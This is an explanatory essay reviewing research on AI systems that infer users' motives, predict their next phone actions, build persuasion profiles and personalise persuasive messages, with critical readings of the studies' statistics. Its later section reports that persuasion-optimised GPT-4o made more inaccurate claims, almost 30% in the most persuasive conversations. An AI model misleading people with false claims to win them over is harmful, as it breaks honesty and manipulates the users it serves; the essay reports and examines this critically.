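An assistant that knows only what people do tends to help them do more of it. If a student keeps asking ChatGPT to do her homework, a personalised assistant may learn to do it for her, even if she is taking the course to understand the subject. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Behavior Latticing* to argue that assistants should also infer people's motives.

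Their method builds inferences from observations in layers. In one example, a researcher named Amy asks ChatGPT to make part of her paper more theoretically grounded. It writes a new draft, which she calls too pretentious, and she tells it to only refine the text. She also keeps adjusting its wording to sound more like her own. From these observations, a language model infers that Amy wants AI to speed up her writing, but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice.

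The next layer compares conclusions from different conversations or days. Here the model infers that Amy wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it records that this applies when she presents academic work. The structure is a lattice because each conclusion can draw on several observations and share them with other conclusions.

The model looks for tensions and recurring patterns rather than shared topics. When the researchers ran ordinary clustering software on Amy's computer activity, it grouped her messages and web pages about an air show. The lattice instead grouped a question to ChatGPT about her results, a request for Gemini to turn her notes into prose, and her own writing about the dangers of relying too much on AI.

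Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then gave 174 ratings of statements from the lattice and GUM on a scale from −3 to 3. When asked whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, and not just what they did, they gave the lattice's statements an average of 1.17 and GUM's −0.37. They rated GUM's statements as more accurate, with an average of 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the lattice's.

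Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lattice provides more depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in their main test (*p* = 0.08). But it was significant in another test in their appendix (*p* = 0.04). The lattice is probably a little less accurate, as one would expect of software that explains behaviour as well as describing it.

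The ratings are also hard to interpret, because people often accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate, which is part of the appeal of horoscopes. One insight in the lattice was that a participant's productivity tools showed an intent to work but did not always direct his behaviour, which would fit many graduate students. Asking participants to rate statements about someone else as well would have shown how much of the accuracy was specific to them. The instructions also required the model to produce at least three insights from each set of observations, so it had to find motives even on an uneventful day. One participant in the next study found some of the insights "dramatized".

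In that study, 12 other people tried Dawn, an assistant that uses the lattice to decide what help to offer. Dawn built each lattice from three days of recordings and took the person's tasks from the last day. Participants rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks. Half the actions came from Dawn and half from an assistant that had the relevant facts about the task but no information about the person's motives. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's actions scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, and the other assistant's scored 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

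For a report on AI and social media, the ordinary assistant proposed an outline with sources. Dawn had inferred that the user switched between apps when her work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. People rated such proposals favorably, but the study did not test whether following them improved anyone's work.

### Motives the user had not noticed

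Some participants learned something about themselves from the lattice. One often checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and his peers' salaries. He knew he did these things but hadn't connected them until the lattice suggested that he judged himself by external measures. Another said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the lattice's conclusion about them.

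In a case like this, the software has found a pattern and proposed an explanation for it. Anyone with the recording could check the pattern by counting how often he looked at the rankings, but the explanation is harder to check. His feeling that it is right is some evidence, but another explanation might have felt right too, such as that he was looking for a job and wanted to know what he was worth.

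Zhao and colleagues argue that inferring such motives serves users because people often can't say what they need, even when asked. An assistant that waits for instructions will miss those needs, and one that copies past behaviour may reinforce habits the user wants to change. Dawn's ratings give this argument some support.

The software also has to judge which motives and habits are good for the user, and it can get this wrong. The lattice described one participant's cooking with friends as a problem because it took time away from his research. He agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was bad for him. The statement still influenced how he saw himself, at least briefly, by making him wonder whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much.

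The researchers acknowledge the risks of paternalism and persuasion. They suggest that a social media feed could use the lattice to show fewer boastful posts to someone who tends to compare herself with her peers. A company selling luxury handbags could use the same information to target her.

### Predicting the next two minutes

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) tests next action prediction, which means using a record of what someone has done on a device to predict what they will do next. The test doesn't depend on what users think of the results. The paper's system, LongNAP, is given the last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. An action might be opening an app or scrolling through a list, and lasts about 15 seconds on average, so the predictions cover about two minutes.

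The data included 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 adults in the United States, covering about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks in March and April 2021. A model that reads images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 descriptions of actions.

LongNAP makes each prediction in two stages. Suppose a researcher has just read difficult reviews of her paper. The model first writes a short note about what she might do, then uses the note to search a memory of earlier actions and notes. The search may show that she puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and likes to divide up work. The model then revises its note and predicts that she will look through her experiment results and message her co-authors to share out the revisions.

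To train the system, the researchers wait and see what the user does. With recordings from 2021, they only had to look further ahead in the data. LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction, and a separate language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the user did. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely, and the best note goes into the memory.

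The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. The same underlying model scored 0.18 without training and 0.21 after standard fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate the recorded actions. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a stronger general model, scored 0.27 when given relevant examples from the person's history.

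These scores measure how closely predictions matched what the user did, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The researchers counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5. In their example, the user switched back and forth between a cricket match and a dashboard of experiment results. A prediction that scored 0.52 had the user watch the match in full screen, leave full screen and look at the dashboard, but then go to YouTube and scroll through the comments. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the general activity and several of the steps are right, while other steps are wrong or missing.

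By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions were well aligned. The researchers also ran the model 20 times on each situation and treated close agreement between the results as a sign of confidence. In the tenth of situations where the results agreed most closely, 25.9% of predictions were well aligned.

The judge could be strict. It gave only 0.20 to a prediction that a user would filter property listings and scroll through them, when the user actually clicked on a series of prices on a map of properties. The prediction was right that the user was looking for a home. The descriptions LongNAP had to match were also imperfect. The researchers' labelling method scored about 0.60 against human descriptions of computer use when it had no record of clicks and keystrokes, and the phone data had no such record.

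Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two highest scores was for someone who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Gemini did nearly as well on this person, at 0.42.

The researchers also trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others. It averaged about 0.26, 13% better than Gemini, but beat Gemini on only three of the five. Models trained on those same five people had averaged about 0.38. The shared model could also search each new person's history, so the difference suggests that two weeks of training on someone's own behaviour makes predictions about them much more accurate.

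LongNAP used a small model with seven billion parameters, and some of the training stopped for lack of money while scores were still rising. Current models would probably do better. The researchers have also released a version that trains continuously and discards each recording after use, which reduces the raw data it keeps, but the model retains what it has learned about the user.

### How predictable people are

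One in six may seem low compared with a well-known result from phone records. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, concluded that people's movements are potentially 93% predictable. They studied three months of records from 45,000 people, which showed the nearest tower whenever someone used their phone. The 93% refers to predicting which tower a person would be near in a given hour, and each tower covered about three square kilometres.

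The 93% is a theoretical ceiling based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who moved at random between 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. The typical user's entropy, taking account of the order and timing of their movements, was only 0.8 bits. This is like choosing at random between 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 places. A result called Fano's inequality then gives the highest success rate, Π, that any prediction method could achieve for someone with entropy *S* who visits *N* places:

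*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

*H*(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

The term *H*(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. For 64 places and Π = 0.93, the terms are 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly 0.8 bits.

Song and colleagues' 93% figure is a ceiling on how predictable people's locations are, not the accuracy of a system they built. Guessing each person's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) later used satellite location data from 604 people to show that such ceilings are high mostly because people stay where they are. The ceiling fell to about 71% for predicting which place someone would go to next.

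The ceiling on how well people's movements can be predicted also depends on who is moving and why. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports a typical ceiling of about 40% for users of Gowalla, an app that encouraged people to discover new places.

These figures aren't directly comparable to LongNAP's, because choosing from a list of familiar places is much easier than describing the next eight things someone will do on a phone. But they show how much prediction relies on routine. Song and colleagues found that people's locations were most regular at night and least regular around lunchtime and between six and seven in the evening. At those less regular times, many people are deciding where to eat or whether to stop at a shop, so prediction may be weakest when a business would most like to influence them.

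Predicting what will happen in someone's life is harder still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used detailed data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and job loss. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

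No model had an *R*² above 0.25, according to the blog post *How 457 data scientists failed to predict life outcomes* (2020). Even the best models removed no more than a quarter of the squared error of predicting the average for everyone. An *R*² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, not far above the 0.4 for predicting personality from phone logs.

A simpler measure of accuracy would have made the models look much better. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data were evicted. A model that predicted no evictions would therefore be right about 94% of the time but useless for finding families at risk.

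A continuous record might allow better predictions than a survey. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they wrote. The predictions were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessments. However, some outcomes depend on events outside the person's record. An assistant with access to every email an employee ever wrote may still have no information about the company's plan to close the office.

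### Whether accuracy gives power to influence

None of the three Stanford projects tested whether knowing more about someone makes it easier to change what they do. In the studies of GUM and the lattice, people rated statements and suggestions. LongNAP predicted recordings made five years earlier, so it could not influence the people in them.

A nearly certain prediction may leave little room for influence. If Layla has a 98% chance of opening a shopping app before bed, a notification can raise that by at most two percentage points. If her chance is 50%, a notification could make a much bigger difference, but she is also much harder to predict.

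LongNAP's low scores don't show that such a system would be bad at targeting people. The prediction about the property map scored only 0.20, but an estate agent would still find it useful to know that the person was looking for a home.

An assistant can also influence someone when it gets things wrong. One of Gumbo's users had put off listening to a podcast their adviser recommended. Gumbo outlined connections between the podcast and the user's research, which the user thought were "total garbage". But the suggestion finally got them to listen, and they then worked on the ideas for hours.

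It can be hard to tell a good prediction from successful influence. In an early study for Lumière, experts in another room watched people use Excel and sent them advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. When the advice was wrong, users often tried the features it mentioned anyway. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed the user's goal, and sent more advice of the same kind.

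LongNAP waits to see what the user does, which could cause the same problem if the system also makes suggestions while learning. Suppose it predicts that Layla will buy something at eleven o'clock and then shows her an offer at that time. If she buys it, the prediction gets a high score, even if she would otherwise have gone to bed. Training would then reward the system for changing her behaviour as well as for predicting it. To separate these effects, the company would have to withhold the offer on randomly chosen nights and see how often she bought something anyway.

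## Persuasion profiles: learning which appeals work on whom

A company that can measure how Layla responds to an offer can also test different ways of making it. It could tell her that a boxing coach recommends the gloves, that most of her class has bought a pair, or that only three pairs are left. In 2010 the researchers Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles proposed software that keeps the goal fixed and learns which kind of appeal works best on each person. They called the resulting estimates a persuasion profile. The profile records which appeals tend to work on a customer, whatever the book, whereas a bookshop's ordinary recommendations depend on which books the customer likes.

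Researchers usually take the appeals from a list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to follow experts (authority), do what others do (consensus), want what is running out (scarcity) and stick to what they have already said or done (commitment). They also return favours (reciprocity) and agree to requests from people they like (liking). These appeals are shortcuts, but not necessarily tricks. A coach may well know more about gloves than Layla does. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) point out that a product may be almost out of stock because earlier buyers thought it was good.

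The case for profiles depends on people responding differently to the same appeal. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier work in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could backfire for up to 35% of people. That figure is probably too high, because each person's estimate came from only a few responses and some of the negative estimates must have been due to chance. *Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) describes a clearer case, an earlier experiment in which reminding people of a previous commitment made those who value consistency more likely to comply and others less likely.

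### Asking people or watching them

A system can build a persuasion profile from a questionnaire or from behaviour. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) calls these explicit and implicit personalisation. A questionnaire lets the system tailor its messages from the first one. But Mayer and colleagues doubt that many people would fill one in before using an app, and people may be wrong about what persuades them. Before a trial of email reminders, Kaptein and van Halteren asked 80 people how motivating they found each message. They rated expert advice highest, with an average of 4.2 out of 7, and the plain reminder lowest, with 3.5. In the trial, the response rate was lowest among people who received only expert advice and highest among those who received only the plain reminder, although the differences could have been due to chance.

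To learn from behaviour, a system must be able to recognise the person, make the same request in several ways, and tell whether each attempt worked. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a building whose owners want visitors to use a revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door next to it. A camera recognises each visitor, a screen shows one of several appeals, and the camera records which door the visitor takes.

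The system in this example doesn't need to know the visitor's name, income or worries. Similarly, the server that chose the messages in the email trial stored a scrambled identifier for each user and a record of which messages had worked, but no names, ages or health data. Limits on collecting sensitive data would therefore do little to prevent this kind of profile.

A continuous record would mainly help measure whether an appeal worked. Suppose a fitness app tells someone to run for 30 minutes, and fourteen hours later she runs for 20. The app can't easily determine whether its message influenced her. An assistant with access to her texts might find that a friend had invited her to run.

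### How the estimates change

Suppose expert advice has worked on other users about 20% of the time, and the system has never tried it on Layla. It can describe its uncertainty about her with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Beta(2, 8) has an average of 20%. It treats what the system knows from other users as if it were ten messages to Layla, of which two had worked. Each real message then adds one to the first number if it works and one to the second if it fails:

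Beta(*a*, *b*) → Beta(*a* + successes, *b* + failures)

If five of the first ten messages work, Beta(2, 8) becomes Beta(7, 13), and the estimate rises to 7/20, or 35%.

Layla's own response rate is 50%, but that comes from only ten messages. Someone whose true rate is 20% will still respond to at least five messages out of ten about 3% of the time, so among a million such users, about 33,000 would look at least as responsive as Layla by chance. Pulling each estimate towards the average for other users corrects for this, and the correction shrinks as evidence about the individual builds up. If Layla went on to respond to 20 messages out of 40, her estimate would be 44%. The pull should be stronger when people respond in similar ways, because the average is then a better guide to any one person.

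A system that always sent the appeal with the highest estimate might never learn that another works better. The email system therefore drew a random number from each appeal's distribution and sent the appeal with the highest draw. If authority were at Beta(7, 13) for Layla and scarcity still at Beta(2, 8), the system would try scarcity about one time in six, and less often if scarcity kept failing.

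This method assumes that each appeal has a fixed success rate for each person, so it doesn't account for the possibility that Layla will get tired of hearing from boxing coaches.

### The email reminders

The email trial involved 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who didn't connect it for three days got a reminder, and another after six days. A reminder counted as a success if the user connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the email.

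Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned users to four groups. The first got a plain reminder, and the second got reminders with a line of expert advice, the appeal that had been rated highest. The third got a random mix of plain reminders and appeals to authority, consensus and scarcity. For the fourth, the system used each person's profile to choose from the same messages.

| Reminders | Average success rate | Users who dropped out |
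|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Expert advice | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen by profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, but the overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The evidence for profiles comes from how the success rate changed over time. It fell in every group as people received more reminders, but in a statistical model it fell more slowly with profiles than with plain reminders or expert advice. The model assumed all four groups started from the same rate, which is questionable because they received different messages from the beginning. Even in this model, profiles were not significantly better than the random mix (*p* = 0.13). The differences in dropout were not significant either.

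The system had little data on each user. The average user received about nine reminders, spread over four kinds of message, and responded to two or three. The starting estimates came from the ratings by 80 people, because nobody had yet measured responses to the emails. Those estimates predicted a response rate near 50% for every appeal, about twice the real rate, though the system gave them only as much weight as one or two messages. An assistant that makes several suggestions a day could collect more evidence about a person in a week than this system did in months.

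### The snacking messages

The best-known result in favour of profiles comes from *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), a study of text messages meant to reduce snacking. Kaptein and colleagues first tested a questionnaire about susceptibility to different appeals on 215 people, then ran a two-week trial with 73 others. Participants recorded their snacks throughout and received a daily message in the second week. Some got the kind of appeal that best fitted their questionnaire answers, some the kind that fitted worst, and some a random selection. The study reports that the best-fitted messages reduced snacking more than the worst-fitted or random ones.

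Mayer and colleagues, who had worked on the same project, reanalysed the data two years later and got a different result. They kept only the 55 people who had filled in their diaries on at least two days in each week, and their model accounted for differences in how much people snacked to begin with. With well-fitted messages, the average number of unhealthy snacks a day fell from 1.10 to 0.65, or 40%. With badly fitted ones, it went from 1.21 to 1.27, effectively no change. It fell most with random messages, from 1.14 to 0.47, or 59%.

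Well-fitted messages were significantly better than badly fitted ones but not better than random ones. Mayer and colleagues conclude that well-fitted and random messages are equally effective, but groups of 21 and 18 people are too small to support that conclusion. The data are compatible with anything from well-fitted messages preventing 0.2 more snacks a day than random ones to their preventing almost 0.7 fewer.

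Still, the result makes profiles seem less useful. Comparing well-matched appeals with deliberately mismatched ones shows that people differ, but a business without profiles would realistically send a mix of appeals, not deliberately mismatched ones. Mayer and colleagues suggest that variety may help, because even a well-chosen appeal gets boring after several days. If they are right, a health app could stop using persuasion profiles and lose little of its usefulness.

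Persuasion profiles may help assistants more than these trials suggest, because the snacking study left out appeals to reciprocity and liking. Its designers thought a text message couldn't do someone a favour or stand in for a personal relationship. But an assistant does favours for its user all day, and many users like their assistants.

### Results from online shops

Trials in online shops have been more favourable. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) compared a shop that learned customers' profiles with a version that did not adapt, and reports higher revenues for the adaptive shop. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, 2018) describes three field studies in which the site changed its sales appeals as each customer browsed. Customers clicked significantly more often when the appeals adapted than when they did not.

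These results come from real customers rather than people filling in diaries for a researcher, but a click is a much smaller step than a purchase. The snacking data also show why the comparison matters. Software that beats a single fixed appeal may have learned about each customer, or may only have shown customers more variety.

### Personality targeting on Facebook

An advertiser can also guess which appeal will work from a person's personality, without first trying any on them. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues reported three Facebook campaigns that did this and reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who liked pages more popular with extraverts or introverts, or with people high or low in openness to experience. Advertisements matched to the audience's personality drew up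 to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or standard ones.

The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women, with some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. It reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Matching the advertisement to the woman's personality raised the chance of a purchase by about half, but that is roughly five extra buyers for every 100,000 people.

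Eckles, with Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, objected that the campaigns were not true experiments. The researchers chose the audiences and the advertisements, but Facebook's software selected the people within each audience who saw each advertisement, favoring those most likely to respond. The people who saw one advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other in ways unrelated to the wording.

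Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The pattern gives them some support, because each audience responded better to its own advertisement. That wouldn't happen just because one advertisement was better or one audience bought more make-up. But it could happen if Facebook was better at finding keen buyers for the extraverted advertisement among the extraverts, and for the introverted one among the introverts. Only random assignment within each audience would settle the question, so the campaigns are suggestive evidence that matching works but a poor guide to the size of the effect.

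### Predicting which argument will change someone's mind

The profiles described so far contain a few numbers or a single personality trait. A language model can instead read what someone has written and describe in words what might persuade them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users give a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, so the forum records which arguments worked on whom. The average user in the data had written 784 earlier posts and comments.

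The system reads the user's new post and writes a question about the user that the post leaves open. For a post about healthcare, the question might be whether the user puts personal choice above the common good. The system then searches the user's history for relevant comments, condenses them into a short profile, and gives the profile to another model, which predicts whether a given reply will earn a delta. Park and colleagues had the system write several profiles for each post and trained it to prefer those that led to better predictions, without specifying what a good profile looks like.

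Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score for predicting success rose from 33% without a profile to 47% with one. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. F1 also depends on how readily the model predicts success, so part of the gain may come from a better cut-off.

Another measure in the same study avoids this problem. Given one reply that changed the user's mind and one that did not, the model ranked the successful one higher 68% of the time with a profile and 65% without. For GPT-4o mini, adding a profile lowered the figure from 64% to 63%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may make better use of a person's history. In this test, though, hundreds of earlier comments added little to what the models could predict from the post and the reply.

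Profiles based on demographic traits did worse than the trained ones with every model. The information in the trained profiles also varied by topic. Descriptions of how a user reasons tended to help with some political posts but hurt with some moral ones. The models' rankings of which of a user's old comments were useful were almost unrelated. If the system had found stable facts about what persuades each person, those rankings should have been more similar.

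Park and colleagues only predicted the effects of comments that other people had already written. A company could write twenty arguments, rate them with the same method, and send the highest-scoring one. But trials in which language models try to persuade people are a better test of whether personal data helps.

### Using a profile for something else

Suppose Layla's fitness app learns over a year that she usually does what experts recommend and ignores what other people do. She is happy with this because she exercises more. The app's owner then sells her profile to a lender, which puts a financial adviser's endorsement at the top of its loan offer. The lender doesn't need to know anything about her money or health to do this. Her response to experts may be as useful for selling loans as for getting her to the gym, whereas a list of her favourite exercises would have been useless to the lender.

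Kaptein and Eckles warned of this when they proposed the idea. Kaptein and van Halteren mention the same property as an advantage, because software can use what it learns from one message to predict how a person will respond to another in a different setting.

It is less clear how well a profile built for one purpose works for another in practice. The email system used what it learned from reminders only to choose more reminders. The snacking study comes closer to a test, because it used a general questionnaire to choose messages about food. The questionnaire identified appeals that failed, but its advantage over random messages disappeared in the reanalysis. The Reddit results also suggest that what persuades someone depends heavily on the subject. But a company that keeps the whole history can avoid this problem by writing a new profile for each purpose. Deleting the fitness app's profile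 would then do little to protect Layla if the messages and responses behind it remained.

Telling people about the profile seems an obvious remedy, especially if manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue. Layla could discount the adviser's endorsement if the lender told her it had chosen that appeal because she tends to follow experts. But companies have a reason not to disclose this. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) reports that people were less likely to comply when the system disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. Perhaps the appeals had worked partly because people didn't notice them, or perhaps people dislike being pushed. Either way, a company that discloses its methods can expect to sell less than a competitor that doesn't.

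A vague notice that "messages are personalised" would probably cost the company less, but Layla would not learn what she needs to know from it. The company could also test different wordings of the notice, as it tests the appeals, and keep the one that reduced sales least. On Klenk's account, even a fully disclosed offer would be manipulative, because the lender chose the endorsement only for its effect on Layla.

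Disclosure also comes too early or too late to prevent a profile from being reused. When Layla joins the fitness app, she can't judge what a future lender might do with her responses. By the time she sees the loan offer, the lender already has them. Purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose, addresses the reuse more directly. The app could keep learning what gets her to exercise, but its owner would lose the money it could have made from the lender.

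The 2011 study also found that people complied more when they helped choose the strategy. An assistant could ask Layla whether she would like a coach's advice, a deadline or news of how her friends are doing. She would then know what was influencing her, and the appeal might also work better. Her answer would still be valuable to the lender, so she would need the same limit on its use.

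## One-conversation trials of AI persuasion with and without personal data

Researchers can measure how much personal data adds to a model's persuasive power by giving the model the data in some conversations and withholding it in others. Early trials suggested that even a few facts about a person make a model much more persuasive. The largest trial found that such facts add very little, although the models changed people's opinions considerably without them.

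### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned the topics and sides at random. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

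GPT-4 with personal data did best. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without the data. This means that if we picked one debate of each kind at random, and one was more persuasive than the other, it would be GPT-4's about 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). GPT-4's average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Humans with the data did no better than humans without it.

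These figures compare GPT-4 with people. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it (*p* = 0.04), but this result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the figure to *p* = 0.07 and withdraws the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. The best estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, but the results are compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. If a debate with the data were compared with one without it, GPT-4 with the data would win about 60% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%.

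The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to assistants. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they were assigned to argue. The trial may therefore have partly measured how well an opponent counteracted the persuasive effect of arguing for a position, which people rarely do when they ask an assistant for advice.

### Advertisements written for one personality

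Sandra Matz, who had led the Facebook campaigns, later tested whether a language model could write the matched advertisements. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. The prompts were very short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the model's messages and took a personality test.

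The first two studies compared an advertisement for extraverts with one for introverts. In the larger study, with 471 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.29 standard deviations further towards the extravert version. Advertisements matched to openness and conscientiousness also appealed more to people with those traits, but matching to agreeableness had no effect. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 tests found a significant benefit from matching.

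Most of these tests, like the snacking study, compared a well-matched message with a badly matched one, but the final study compared a personalized message with a generic one. The researchers recruited 297 people whose personalities they knew from earlier studies, and had ChatGPT write an advertisement tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. People rated the personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.24 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay $58 more for the trip on a scale that went up to $2,000. Both effects were just under 0.2 standard deviations. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant.

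Nobody in these studies had to spend any money, and the effects were weaker on the amounts people said they would pay than on their ratings. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one version of an advertisement, matching improved ratings but had no significant effect on the amount people said they would pay.

Personalising a message for the wrong kind of person can also make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and reports that personalised messages beat generic ones in one study but not in another, and that mismatched messages did worse than generic ones. An assistant with a mistaken user model might therefore be less persuasive than one with no user model.

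### The largest trial

An experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave an early sign that personal data might not matter much. Their AI-written political messages changed agreement by around 6%, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that messages tailored with up to nine personal attributes were no more effective on average than a good generic message.

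Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then ran a much bigger trial of conversations, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group had no such conversation.

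The researchers randomly varied whether the model used personal data, and tried three ways of using it:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's rating and explanation, along with nine facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
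- In the second and third, they used a reward model, a separate model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the best. In half the cases, it could also take the personal data into account.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, give or take about 0.2, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Other changes made much more difference:

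| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with one from March 2025 | 3.50 |

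The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them must come mostly from post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. The reward model also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average.

The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions for how to argue. In one, moral reframing, they told the model to appeal to the listener's own moral values, which is a form of tailoring. This did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

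A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. But the researchers recruited them through a site that pays people to take part in studies, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot without being paid.

### More claims, and more false ones

The instructions that made models most persuasive worked by getting them to make more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

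This helps explain why personal data added so little, because a model can make claims about nuclear power or housing policy without knowing anything about the listener. But it doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, since instructions that produce more facts may also change the model's tone or make it seem more competent.

They also came with less accurate claims. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information instructions and 78% with other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be the most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

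The false claims were probably a by-product of trying to persuade. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model may keep making claims after it runs out of good evidence. An assistant trained to persuade might therefore give Layla worse information, even if the company that trained it never wanted it to lie.

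### A few facts and a whole record

These trials gave the models very little information about each person. Someone's age and party reveal much less than months of messages, purchases and heart rates, and a written explanation of a political view is only slightly more informative than age and party. Salvi and colleagues expected that psychological details such as personality or moral values would strengthen the effect.

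As with persuasion profiles, that depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose a model can choose between two arguments. Each person would move 10 points in response to the better one for them and 8 in response to the worse, and each argument is the better one for half of the people. Choosing at random then moves people 9 points on average. If a profile allows the model to choose correctly 70% of the time, the average rises to 9.4. More generally, if the model chooses correctly with probability *q* and the gap between the two arguments is *g* points, personal data adds

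(2*q* − 1) × *g* / 2

In this example, even a perfect profile would add only one point, because the gap *g* is 2 points. With a gap of 10 points, the same 70% accuracy would add two points and a perfect profile would add five. The small effects in the political trials could therefore mean that people respond to political arguments in similar ways, or that the models had poor information about people, which is the only case in which more data would help.

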